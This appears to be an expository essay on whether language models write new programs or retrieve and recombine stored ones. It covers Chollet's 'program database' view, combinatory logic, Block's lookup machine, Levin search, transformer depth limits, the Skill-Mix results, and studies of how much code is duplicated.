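# Can retrieving and recombining stored programs produce new ones?

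## The claim that language models look programs up instead of writing them

Program synthesis is the automatic production of a computer program that meets a specification. The specification may be a description in English, a set of tests the program must pass, or a few example inputs and their outputs. Large language models now do this routinely, but people disagree about how. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, has compared these models to a database of programs. In his view, they retrieve and blend stored programs, while a programmer can write one for a problem that nobody has prepared for.

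A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next word or word fragment in a large body of text and code. The model writes an answer or a program by predicting one word or fragment after another.

### A task with three examples

Suppose a program should turn the list [3, 9, 4] into 13, [10, 2, 2, 5] into 15, and [1, 8] into 9. One line of Python fits all three examples: `sum(sorted(xs)[-2:])`. It sorts the list from smallest to largest and adds the last two entries, which are the two largest numbers.

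Wrong programs can give the right answer on some of these examples. "Add the largest number to the last one" gives 13 and 15 on the first two lists and fails only on the third, where it gives 16. A program that keeps the last two entries before sorting has the right parts in the wrong order. It still gives 13 on the first list, but it gives 7 on the second. Having the parts, choosing how to arrange them and checking the result are different things, and a system may be good at one and poor at another.

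A program store is anything that holds reusable programs or fragments, such as an archive of code, a library of named routines or the weights of a trained model. If a system's store held the line above and the system reproduced it word for word, or nearly so, this is *recitation*. If the store held a general routine for adding the k largest entries of a list, perhaps in another programming language, and the system set k to 2, this is *retrieval*, which means finding a known program and applying it in a new surface form.

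*Interpolation* requires programs to be stored as points in a continuous space, so that there are other points between any two of them. If one stored program returns the largest entry in a list and another adds the three largest, the point halfway between them might add the two largest. It might also average the two programs' answers, which on the second list gives 13.5 instead of the correct 15.

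*Recombination* is joining stored parts into an arrangement that the store does not contain. Here the store would contain sorting, cutting and adding, each from a different program, but not all three in this order. A program is novel relative to a store if the store does not contain its arrangement of parts. The same line of code can therefore be novel for one system and a copy for another, and the line alone is not enough to tell which.

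### Chollet's database

*How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, an essay Chollet published in October 2023, describes a language model as a database of programs. It starts with word2vec, a 2013 Google system that represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a point in a space. Words that often occur together ended up close together, and some directions in the space acquired meanings that nobody had trained for. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point near "queen". Chollet says a language model holds millions of similar transformations, which he calls vector programs, and that these can be functions of any complexity rather than simple additions.

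A prompt, the text that a user gives the model, then works as a database query. In the request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, Chollet treats "rewrite this in the style of" as a program key, which identifies a location in the store. "Shakespeare" and the poem are the program's inputs, and the reply is its output. A different wording, such as "lyrically rephrase", retrieves a neighbouring program that behaves a little differently, which is why users have to try different wordings to find one that works. Because the store is continuous, users can also retrieve programs that training did not put there, though some of the results will be wrong or meaningless. In June 2024, Chollet gave the physicist Sean Carroll the example of a model that merges talking like Shakespeare with talking like a pirate. He added that programs written in explicit logic do not blend in this way.

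Chollet called this a mental model and advised readers to keep others too, including the ordinary one of a generator of likely text. The caution is warranted, because the analogy leaves open the important question of whether the store holds one program per author or one program for all authors. Early in the essay, Chollet writes the Shakespeare transformation as a single function that takes a poem. Later, he makes Shakespeare an input to a more general function that would take any author. Both kinds of store would respond to this prompt in much the same way, but the general program is already a reusable part, separate from the material it works on.

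In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, also from June 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Chollet on what fetching means. He gave the example of a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions on which models were by then scoring about 95 percent. A class has 30 students; a fifth are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are none of these ages? Chollet replied that people use the word "reasoning" for two different activities. A solver may recognise the puzzle, fetch a template it already has, put in the new numbers and run it. A solver without such a template must build a program on the spot from "bits and pieces of existing programs". Either method can give the right answer, 11. Chollet considers building much harder than fetching, and said that language models fetch.

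In Chollet's view, a larger database of templates can handle more tasks, so it has more skill. But he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* expresses this as the ratio of the range of new situations a system can handle to the information it started with, whether learned or built in.

With Carroll, he contrasted a database with a programmer. In conventional software, he argued, the intelligence belongs to the person who understood the task and foresaw the cases, not to the finished program, which is static. He compared a language model to GitHub, the website where programmers publish open-source code, and intelligence to the programmer, who knows far less than GitHub contains but can respond to something new. Making GitHub a thousand times larger would produce "just a bigger GitHub", still without that ability.

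Part of this is true by definition. If what a system knows and what it can do grow in step, the ratio between them stays the same. Whether they do grow in step is a factual question. When Patel asked why larger models need fewer examples to learn a new pattern, Chollet did not dispute that they do. He said they have more reusable building blocks to draw on, and that the advantage lasts as long as the new pattern is a good match for the old ones. He thereby conceded that a larger store makes learning more efficient, at least for patterns close to what it holds. Chollet also argued, to Carroll, that developers had already used practically all the data there was, so if size could turn a database into a programmer, we would know by now. This is evidence about the models of 2024, but it is much too little to show that no quantity of stored programs would ever do it.

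### The programmer recombines too

Chollet thinks that even programmers create from existing material. His textbook divides intelligence into two processes: extracting compact, reusable abstractions from experience, and recombining them on the fly to fit a new situation. This rests on what he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis, that a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning" make up everything anyone encounters, much as a few glass beads and some mirrors produce endless patterns. On this view, no intelligence could handle a future that shared nothing with the past.

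Programmers also recombine old parts when they write programs, so recombination cannot distinguish a mere database from a programmer. The dispute is about whether the model recombines parts, how far it can go, and what resources this takes.

Chollet has given different answers about whether models can recombine at all. He told Carroll that a program database has a limited ability to do so. In the textbook, which covers events up to 2025, he writes that classic deep learning models have "zero ability to recombine what they know at test time", meaning once training is over. One well-documented case of recombination would refute the textbook's claim, but no number of cases would refute what he told Carroll unless someone specifies the limit.

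In the Patel interview, Chollet compared two kinds of system for solving ARC puzzles. One kind starts from 100 to 200 basic operations, called primitives, and searches for a solution by trying programs built from them and keeping those that pass a check. These programs can be deep combinations of the primitives. The other kind was a small language model that Jack Cole, a competitor, retrained briefly on each test puzzle. It had millions of building blocks but combined them only shallowly. Chollet described Cole's method as effectively a form of program synthesis, and placed the two kinds of system at opposite ends of one spectrum. He expected the best results in between, from a system with a rich learned store and a fairly deep search. A neural network would suggest where to look, because blind search soon takes too much computation. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*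 reports that he later proposed a "programmer-like meta-learner" along these lines.

If the database and the programmer differ in how deeply they search, a model that does more work on each problem should behave more like the programmer. Chollet accepted this within months. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that OpenAI's o-series, models that work through many intermediate steps before they answer, had fixed earlier models' inability to recombine programs. His claim about pure lookup is therefore best read as applying to models that answer directly, with frozen weights and no search. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Chollet and colleagues still made a milder claim, that knowledge coverage limits how well the leading models reason. By September 2026, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was building compact symbolic models of unfamiliar games, according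 to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### What Patel objected, and how Chollet answered

Several of Patel's objections amounted to asking whether people do anything different from language models. A baby shown the axioms of set theory won't start producing mathematics. Children spend years drilling algebra, then geometry, then calculus, and Patel wondered how that differs from training a model on many examples.

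Chollet granted that building a program on the spot takes building blocks, so memory is indispensable, and that a child who learns to add is memorizing an algorithm in order to reapply it, just as a model does. But he held that people, unlike models, are not limited to memory. Patel complained that Chollet was calling the same performance skill in a child and memorization in a model, which seems a fair complaint about vocabulary. It doesn't address Chollet's claim that people can manage when no memorized method fits. Testing whether a model can do the same requires problems for which it has no method in memory, and it is hard to be sure a problem qualifies when the training data covers much of the internet.

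Patel had a stronger argument, based on compression. A model has a fixed number of weights, so it cannot simply copy its training text into them. Small networks that learn arithmetic sometimes memorize their examples first and then, after much more training, find a rule that also works on new ones, an effect called grokking. Chollet explained this by the principle that the shortest program consistent with the data generalizes best. He agreed that the result is real generalization, and that language models face the same pressure to compress and so build each new program from pieces they already hold. For example, a model short of space would keep one program that adds the k largest numbers, rather than separate programs for the two, three and four largest, and would probably share the sorting step with other programs. Patel asked why this process should ever stop, since programs for single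 skills could lead to programs that cover several, and perhaps eventually to a general ability to learn skills.

Chollet answered that the model is a curve fitted to data, and that such a curve generalizes only locally, to inputs much like its training data. But his textbook allows that a continuous space can, to an extent, represent discrete programs if there are enough coefficients. He objects there that this is inefficient, because a network that has learned from masses of data to sort five numbers needs retraining to sort ten, while a few lines of Python will sort a list of any length. This is a reason to doubt that models will generalize further, but it doesn't prove that they can't. His argument about timing is stronger. Compression happens during training and leaves the model with parts, but grokking doesn't show whether the model can combine those parts in a new way when it is given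 a question.

Patel also passed on a suggestion from an earlier guest, Trenton Bricken, that intelligence is just memory with associations at many levels. On this view, Sherlock Holmes needs only a few clues because he has already learned the high-level connections. And since a brain is made of synapses, a person who "synthesizes a program" must be finding the right circuit among them. Chollet agreed and said it was a matter of degree. A memory that reaches only slightly past its examples will not be very adaptable, but one with a deep search on top can be. He had already accepted that language models cover the earliest part of the same spectrum, so little is left of a difference in kind between looking programs up and writing them.

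Patel asked whether creativity itself could be interpolation in a space with more dimensions, since scientists mostly juxtapose existing ideas and try small departures from them. Chollet agreed that interpolation can be creative, and said that even someone searching for a proof draws on the remembered shapes of other proofs. He was harsher about language models when talking to Carroll, saying that they cannot invent anything because they only interpolate, and that they surprise us only because nobody has seen all of their training data. As an example of real invention, he gave genetic algorithms, which vary a population of candidate designs, keep the best and repeat. One such algorithm designed an antenna that, in his view, no model trained on every existing antenna could have produced.

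This debate has no agreed limit on what counts as "interpolation". Patel protested that whenever a model copes with something new, Chollet calls it interpolation. Chollet replied that interpolation cannot cope with every kind of novelty, or language models would already have general intelligence. He may be right, but he gives no way of recognising interpolation in a particular case. The same problem arose when Patel brought up Google's Gemini 1.5. Given a dictionary and a grammar book, the model could translate into a language that has fewer than 200 living speakers and was not in its training data. Chollet assumed that it was reusing a suitable template from that data. Perhaps it was, but that explanation fits any success unless someone can produce the template.

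Failures on slightly altered problems are better evidence for Chollet's side. Early versions of ChatGPT, asked to compare one kilogram of steel with two kilograms of feathers, answered that they weigh the same, which is the correct answer to the famous version of the riddle. Chollet observed a similar failure with a letter-shifting cipher, which models could handle only for the most common shifts. A solver with the general method could handle any shift. Developers later fixed the feathers error, according to Chollet by adding training examples for that kind of query, whereas a person who had the mistake explained to them would correct the whole class of errors at once.

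Patel's most practical objection was that if training covers nearly everything, we may not need a system that can handle tasks *out of distribution*, that is, unlike its training examples. Chollet conceded that memory would be enough in a world that never changed, and noted that many insects get by on behaviour that evolution has wired in. But the world changes, and nobody can collect training data for situations that do not exist yet. He counted software development among the jobs that are full of novelty, and thought that if a language model were passed off as a programmer, the employer would probably find out on the first day. His main evidence was that companies still employed software engineers, who used models mostly to paste in common snippets. This is some evidence about the tools of 2024 but little evidence about whether models can synthesize programs, since companies have many reasons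 to keep engineers.

Chollet said he would change his mind about language models if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model meets a task that is truly new relative to its training data and adapts to it on the fly. Judging such cases involves three questions about the store, whether it is an archive of code or a set of weights. The first is whether it contains the necessary parts. For the task of adding the two largest numbers, these are sorting, cutting and adding, in a form that works on any list. The second is whether a system can find the right arrangement of parts and distinguish it from those that only happen to pass the first example or two. The third is whether a larger store helps by supplying missing parts and templates, or mostly adds wrong combinations that a search has to get through.

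## What theory says about reaching new programs by combining old ones

Two parts are enough to build every program that a computer can run. Combinatory logic, which Moses Schönfinkel introduced in the 1920s and Haskell Curry developed, is a notation in which programs consist entirely of combinators, functions that only rearrange their inputs and apply them to one another. Writing one expression after another means applying the first to the second. The notation needs only two combinators, K and S, which follow these rules:

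`K x y = x`

`S x y z = x z (y z)`

K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs, applies each of the first two to the third, and then applies the first result to the second.

Joining S and K can produce a new program. The expression SKK returns any input unchanged, because `S K K x = K x (K x) = x`. The first step applies the rule for S, with K as both its first and second inputs. The second applies the rule for K, which keeps x and discards (K x). Neither S nor K alone does this, so SKK is new relative to a store that holds only S and K.

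Three rules turn any expression that contains a variable x into a combinator that takes x as its input. The variable x becomes `S K K`. Any part E that does not contain x becomes `K E`. Where the expression applies one part to another, the result is S followed by the converted forms of both parts. For example, f (f x), which applies a function f twice, becomes `S (K f) (S (K f) (S K K))`. Logicians represent the number two as the operation of applying a function twice, and they have similar encodings for the other numbers, choices and loops. With these encodings, S and K generate every computable function.

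In principle, then, recombination is enough, even if the store is almost empty. Any ordinary programming language has a sufficient set of parts, but arranging them is difficult because the number of possible arrangements grows so quickly. There are about 5 million different expressions with ten letters, each S or K, and about 1.9 quadrillion with twenty. Most useful programs would need far more than twenty letters.

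### How much a store can cover

The opposite approach, storing a finished program for every need and building nothing, quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. A Boolean function takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. The inputs have 2^n possible combinations, and the function can return either value for each, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions. That makes 16 functions of two inputs, 256 of three, and 2^256, or about 10^77, of eight. Any one eight-input function is easy to store as a table of 256 zeros and ones, but no physical store could hold a program for each of them.

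Even a single function can be too large to store as a table of answers. A table for adding two 32-digit binary numbers would have 2^64 rows, about 18 billion billion. A circuit that adds them digit by digit, carrying as it goes, needs only about 160 simple logic gates. Chollet's database holds programs, so it could store the circuit instead of the table, and the only obstacle is the number of different functions.

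That number rules out a store of all possible functions, but it doesn't rule out a store of all the functions that anyone will ever ask for. There are fewer than 2^246 programs shorter than 246 bits, so these programs can cover fewer than one in a thousand of the eight-input functions. The other functions have no description much shorter than their own tables. Nearly all the functions that people want are among the rare ones with short programs. Patel had something like the smaller store in mind when he suggested that training might cover nearly everything.

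### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations purely by lookup. It takes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour-long test, and Block supposed that a large team of programmers had recorded all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that match all three sentences so far, and repeats the process until the hour ends.

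Block held that this machine would pass the test with "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun for that exact conversation. He compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Chollet made a similar point to Carroll about conventional software, saying that the intelligence belongs to the person who foresaw the cases.

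Some philosophers reject this conclusion. Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a system has the same cognitive properties as a brain if its outputs depend on its inputs in the same way, whatever goes on in between. His example is a version of Block's machine that runs on an enormous set of spreadsheets. We don't need to settle whether the machine thinks, because on either view somebody recorded every sentence it types. If the conversation were about programming, the machine would write only programs that its makers had already written.

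Block's example does not show that any real system works like this. He considered the objection that the machine would be impossibly large. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's test takes 100 of them, the programmers have to deal with 10^1500 strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that he was refuting a definition of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible. He added that tricks for saving memory would only postpone the explosion in the number of strings, because the machine is meant to substitute memory for intelligence.

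The same arithmetic applies to real models. If a network with billions of weights gives sensible replies in far more conversations than it could store, it must be producing many replies from fewer parts. But it may do this in a simple way. A template with three blanks and a thousand ways to fill each one covers a billion sentences, and Chollet would call that fetching. The size of Block's table therefore rules out only the most extreme kind of lookup, in which every conversation is stored whole.

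Block also discussed Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's proposal that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. He pointed out that anyone who adds this requirement to a behavioural definition of intelligence has conceded his point, since it concerns the internal process. For programs, one can also calculate whether the requirement is met.

### What it costs to find the right arrangement

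Suppose a system has 10 primitives and needs a program of 12 steps, each using one primitive. There are 10^12 candidate programs. Now suppose it also has 10 well-chosen subroutines, each combining several primitives, and that these shorten the program to 4 steps. It then has 20 choices at each step, so there are 20^4, or 160,000, candidates.

Subroutines shorten the search only if they suit the problem. If they are useless for it, the program still takes 12 steps, and the search now has 20^12 candidates, about 4,000 times as many as before. A larger store can also cancel the benefit of good subroutines. If the store reaches 1,000 entries and the program still takes 4 steps, there are 1000^4 candidates, which is 10^12 again.

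A guide, meaning a learned model that proposes which parts to try, changes how many tries are needed. Suppose a program has four parts and the guide gives the right entry a probability of 1/4 at each step. A program drawn from its proposals is then correct with probability (1/4)^4, or 1/256, so a system that keeps drawing will need 256 tries on average. At these probabilities, the average is the same whether the store holds 1,000 entries or a million.

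| Entries in the store | Steps in the program | Guide | Candidates or tries | Bits | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | none | 10^12 | 39.9 | 11.6 days |
| 20, none of the new ones useful | 12 | none | 4.1 × 10^15 | 51.9 | 130 years |
| 20, with useful subroutines | 4 | none | 160,000 | 17.3 | 0.16 seconds |
| 1,000 | 4 | none | 10^12 | 39.9 | 11.6 days |
| any number | 4 | 1/4 for each right choice | 256 on average | 8 | 0.0003 seconds |

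The bits are the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, or roughly how many yes-or-no answers it would take to single one out. The times for the unguided searches are for trying every candidate. The example also assumes that only one arrangement works, but often several do, which shortens the search.

A probability of 1/4 is optimistic, and it can be harder to maintain as the store grows, because the guide has more plausible wrong entries to reject. If the probability falls to 1/32 at each step, the average number of tries rises from 256 to about a million. The average rises nearly as much, to 640,000, if the guide gives three of the right entries a probability of 1/4 but the fourth only 1/10,000. This is a particular problem for new programs, because a guide that has learned from old solutions will probably do worst where a new program differs from them.

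A larger store of programs therefore helps when it shortens solutions, or when the search has a guide good enough to skip most of its contents. DreamCoder tries to do both by adding useful subroutines to its own library and training a neural network to choose among them.

### Searching every program

Leonid Levin's universal search, from the early 1970s, is almost the reverse of Block's machine. It needs no store beyond a programming language and does everything by trial. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces it with the example of two algorithms, where nobody knows which is faster on a given problem. Running both at half speed and stopping when either finds the answer takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin's method does this with all programs at once, giving a program of l bits a 2^-l share of the computing time, so each additional bit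 halves the share. A checker tests each answer the programs produce, and the search ends with the first one that passes.

This search is as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor. If the best program is l bits long, the search takes about 2^(l+1) times as long as running that program and checking its answer, according to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017). The factor stays the same however large the problem's input is, so theorists consider the method optimal. But the factor is so large that nobody uses the method in this form. For example, the line of Python that adds the two largest numbers in a list, `sum(sorted(xs)[-2:])`, has 20 characters. At 8 bits per character, plus 8 to mark the end, it is 168 bits long, and the factor is about 7 × 10^50.

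The factor depends heavily on the language. Suppose a language has 32 symbols, including one each for sorting, keeping the last few entries, the number 2, adding and the end marker. The same program then takes five 5-bit symbols, or 25 bits, and the factor falls to about 67 million. Well-chosen parts thus shorten a search through all programs, just as they shortened the 12-step program. Conversely, Levin (2022) stresses in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that each wasted bit doubles the search time. His search takes solutions in increasing order of program length plus the logarithm of running time, so a longer program that runs quickly can come before a short one that runs for years.

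The same scheme can use a guide. The version in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* bases each program's share of the time on a probability instead of its length, and it runs in phases, doubling every program's time limit with each phase. The search reaches a program with probability 1/256, like the one in the example above, after 256 times that program's running time, to within a small factor. Hutter reports that Jürgen Schmidhuber made universal search practical for some problems, partly by choosing the language carefully and reusing subroutines from simpler problems.

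None of this works without the checker. As *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out, Levin's search is only effective if checking is fast. The search also guarantees only what the checker tests. A computer can check the three examples of adding the two largest numbers almost instantly. But with only the first two examples, "add the largest number to the last one" would also pass, and the search would stop there if it reached that program first. Checking works much better for a formal proof, because a program can check every line. There is no complete test for a request such as "make this website easier to use".

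Levin doubted that a large store explains how people solve new problems. He observed that computers can easily search every mathematics and physics paper ever written, so capacity does not limit them. He suspected that the brain has a universal, efficient, built-in method of guessing that wastes few bits. His evidence was that people largely agree about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome. He called this suspicion just a feeling. His paper leaves open the mathematical question of whether any search method can be nearly free of waste.

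### How many steps a model can chain

A language model could have all the programs it needs and still be unable to run them one after another. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text at once, and each position can draw on information from earlier ones. A result computed in one layer can't be used until the next, so a model with 100 layers has 100 successive stages, whether its input is ten words long or a hundred thousand.

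A transformer's fixed number of layers limits it on tasks such as following five cups while somebody swaps them, two at a time. The obvious method takes one stage for each swap. A faster method works out the combined effect of neighbouring swaps in pairs, then of pairs of pairs, so that 1,000 swaps take about ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the transformer has layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises proofs that a transformer which answers immediately cannot solve such problems for inputs of every length, even with ideal weights. Following the cups means simulating a finite-state machine, a device that has a fixed number of possible states and updates its state as it reads its input. Such a transformer also cannot determine, for networks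 of every size, whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets. These results depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires.

Writing down intermediate steps lifts the limit. Each word or fragment the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so a result from the top layer can go back in at the bottom. In the cup task, the model can write the new arrangement after every swap, so it needs to handle only one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the added power depends on how many steps the model writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight at most. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly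 the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of a tractable problem.

In their proof, Merrill and Sabharwal have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each fragment the transformer writes stands for one step of the machine. The main difficulty is memory, because the transformer has no tape, only a record of earlier steps. They therefore built in a lookup mechanism that searches this record for what the machine last wrote at its current position.

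*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a later result by Li and colleagues, who limited the network's numerical precision more strictly. They too found that writing out steps lets a transformer with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems, which would otherwise take proportionally many layers.

The theorem matters for Chollet's claim because written steps let a model apply one stored program to the output of another, as many times as the problem requires. This supports his distinction between models that answer directly and those that work through a problem first. But the theorem shows only that some setting of the weights could do this in a slightly idealised transformer. It doesn't show that training will find those weights, or that the model will choose the right step each time.

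The limit on models that answer directly is also narrower than it sounds. Sorting a list and adding up numbers both have fast parallel methods, so the limit doesn't rule out adding the two largest numbers. A model that writes code also produces its answer piece by piece, and it can write a loop that repeats a million times without carrying out any of the repetitions. The limit applies more directly when the model has to work out what such a loop will do before writing the first line.

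### Does scaling teach models to combine skills?

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) addresses whether ordinary training produces an ability to recombine. Arora and Goyal start from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because a writer could have continued the text in several ways. They attribute the rest, called the excess, to what the model fails to understand. They rely on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers have fitted to the results of many training runs. In the one they use, increasing both the number of weights and the amount of text tenfold cuts the excess roughly in half.

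The theory also assumes that understanding any piece of text takes a certain number of skills, drawn at random from a long list. Multiple-choice questions about the text can test understanding, and the model's errors on them rise and fall with its excess loss. Arora and Goyal do not need to say what the skills are or what combining them means.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 percent of texts, and a tenfold increase in scale reduces this to 5 percent. If the texts are joined in pairs, at most 10 percent of the pairs contain a mistake, which was the old rate for single texts. The skills that a joined text requires are also a random selection, so one can group them into random pairs and treat each pair as a single, more complex skill. Arora and Goyal use the mathematics of random networks to show that a low overall error rate guarantees competence at most skills, wherever the errors fall.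 By the same calculation, the new model has as good a guarantee on pairs of skills as the old model had on single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight.

In their example, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion words or word fragments is good at them individually. A model trained on 10 trillion should be proficient at most groups of eight. There are about 10^32 ways to pick eight skills in order, so the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them. If the theory is right, training on more text lets a model combine skills in far more ways than the text contains, and Chollet's comparison to a GitHub a thousand times larger would be a poor one.

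However, this result depends heavily on its assumptions. Researchers measure the loss in a scaling law on text the model has not seen, and if skills mix at random, most of that text contains new mixtures of skills. A scaling law in which this loss keeps falling therefore already implies that the model can handle new mixtures. Arora and Goyal show how much follows from this, but not how a network handles those mixtures. They also acknowledge that their guarantee covers only text from the same distribution as the training data.

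Doing well on joined texts also may not show that a model can combine skills. A joined text counts as requiring both irony and arithmetic even if it needs irony only in its first half and arithmetic only in its second, so a model could do well on it by using the two skills separately. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) offers a rival account in which models acquire advanced skills from concepts and more basic skills, instead of directly from text. This account predicts that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, while Arora and Goyal expect gradual improvement.

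*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, 2023) turned the idea into a test. The test draws on 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. It picks a topic and k skills at random, and the model has to write a short passage on the topic that uses all the skills. One prompt asked for at most two sentences about sewing that illustrate metaphor, a red herring and modus ponens (inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P). The limit is always one sentence fewer than the number of skills, so a model cannot simply give each skill its own sentence. This partly answers the doubt about joined texts.

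GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, earned full marks in at least one of three attempts on 94 percent of combinations of two skills, 52 percent of those with four and 29 percent of those with six. GPT-3.5 Turbo, its predecessor, fell from 53 percent with two skills to 8 percent with four. This fits the theory, but the two models may differ in more than size. Meta's Llama 2 chat models are a fairer comparison because they share their training data and method. With two skills, the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights scored 5, 22 and 28 percent. With three, they scored 0, 5 and 2 percent, too close to zero to show much about the effect of scale.

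Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of GPT-4's successful combinations could have occurred in its training text. They multiplied the number of sentences in a large text collection by the frequency of a typical topic and by the frequency of a typical skill, once for each skill in the combination. With four skills, their figures give an average of about five examples per combination, so GPT-4 might have seen every combination. With five skills, the average is at most 0.07, and with six it is below 0.001. On the strictest version of the test, GPT-4 still succeeded on 12 percent of five-skill combinations and 8 percent of six-skill combinations. Even if it had seen and used every example the text could contain, about two fifths of its five-skill successes and nearly all of its six-skill successes would have been new combinations.

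The estimate is good evidence against pure recitation, but it has weaknesses. It assumes that skills occur independently of one another, which Yu and colleagues verified only for pairs. Their frequencies come from RedPajama, an open collection of text, and only stand in for those in OpenAI's training data. GPT-4 also graded its own answers, and the researchers noticed that models tended to grade related models more generously, although human graders disagreed among themselves even more. Preliminary results suggested that training a model on examples of the task raises its score somewhat, so later models may do well partly because they were trained on similar examples.

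Yu and colleagues left a code version of their test to future work. It would be stricter, because the parts of a program usually have to be in the right order, while a passage can include its metaphor and its red herring in either order.

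## How much of new human-written code already exists elsewhere

Programmers publish a great deal of their code, so researchers can search for pieces of one program in others. Chollet and Patel agreed that people build new programs out of old parts. How much of a typical program is old depends mostly on the minimum size of the pieces counted.

Code is made of tokens, the smallest units that carry meaning, such as names, numbers, operators and brackets. The line `sum(sorted(xs)[-2:])`, which adds the two largest numbers in a list, has 12 tokens. Suppose an archive holds only two lines, `sum(sorted(xs))` and `print(ys[-2:])`. Neither adds the two largest numbers, but someone could assemble the whole new line by copying six tokens from each, `sum(sorted(xs)` from the first and `[-2:])` from the second. No run of seven tokens from the new line appears in the archive, so the line counts as entirely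 old if we look for six-token fragments and entirely new if we look for seven-token ones.

### Counting familiar fragments

In *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, Gabel and Su (2010) asked how much of a new project a software engineer with a broken keyboard could finish only by copying and pasting from all the code ever written. To stand in for all existing code, they collected 420 million lines of open-source C, C++ and Java, most of it from Fedora, a version of Linux.

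Checking every token of about 6,000 projects would have taken too long, so they sampled roughly 1,500 tokens from each. They searched the collection for every fixed-length run of tokens that included a sampled token, and counted that token as redundant if at least one of those runs had a match. Because they were interested in accidental similarity, they ignored matches between duplicate files or files with the same name, and they left out the standard import statements at the top of files.

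They used two main matching rules: exact matching, which required every token to be the same, and matching with renaming, which allowed names to differ if they were replaced consistently. The table gives their median estimate of the percentage of a project's tokens that were redundant, first with exact matching and then with renaming. The line counts assume about seven tokens per line, the average in the collection.

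| Fragment length | Approximate lines | C | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 1 | 63.3, 98.3 | 54.5, 97.9 | 69.5, 98.2 |
| 20 tokens | 3 | 7.8, 59.5 | 3.2, 48.1 | 9.6, 72.2 |
| 35 tokens | 5 | 4.1, 14.8 | 0.9, 9.8 | 3.9, 23.0 |
| 77 tokens | 11 | 2.0, 4.5 | 0.1, 1.6 | 1.8, 4.9 |
| 120 tokens | 17 | 1.4, 2.7 | 0.0, 0.7 | 1.3, 2.6 |

Almost every line of new code has the same form as a line that already exists, so an engineer who could only copy and paste could write nearly any program one line at a time. The engineer would rarely find a sizable function to copy whole, because passages of a dozen lines are almost always new.

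The figures with renaming let function names differ too, so `sum(sorted(xs))` matches `len(set(ys))`, although one adds up a list and the other counts its distinct entries. The 98 percent therefore measures the shapes of lines more than what they do. Gabel and Su also tried allowing both renaming and two mismatches in every 20 tokens, which raised the median for Java from 72 to 95 percent. But those two tokens may be exactly what the new task required a programmer to change.

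A smaller experiment by Gabel and Su bears on Chollet's remark about a GitHub a thousand times larger. They measured how much of the code in one strategy game, FreeCol, also appeared in a sample of about 1,000 files, comparing fragments of 20 tokens. They then kept doubling the sample until it reached the full 600,000 files. The redundant share rose quickly at first, but the growth had trailed off well before they had used half the files. They acknowledged that this was only one project and one fragment length, but it suggests that an archive soon contains most of the short fragments it will ever supply.

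Existing code may cover less of an unusual program. Hugin, which stitches photographs into panoramas, had exceptionally low redundancy even for short fragments, and Gabel and Su suspected that its specialised subject was the reason.

### Whole files

Gabel and Su deliberately excluded copied files, but there are a great many of them. Cristina Lopes, Petr Máj and colleagues counted them in *DéjàVu* (2017), reprinted in Máj's *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (2023). They downloaded about 4.5 million GitHub projects in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, leaving out forks, which GitHub labels as copies. These projects contained 428 million code files, of which only 85 million were distinct. Removing exact duplicates would leave 60 percent of the files in Java, 29 percent in Python, 27 percent in C++ and 6 percent in JavaScript.

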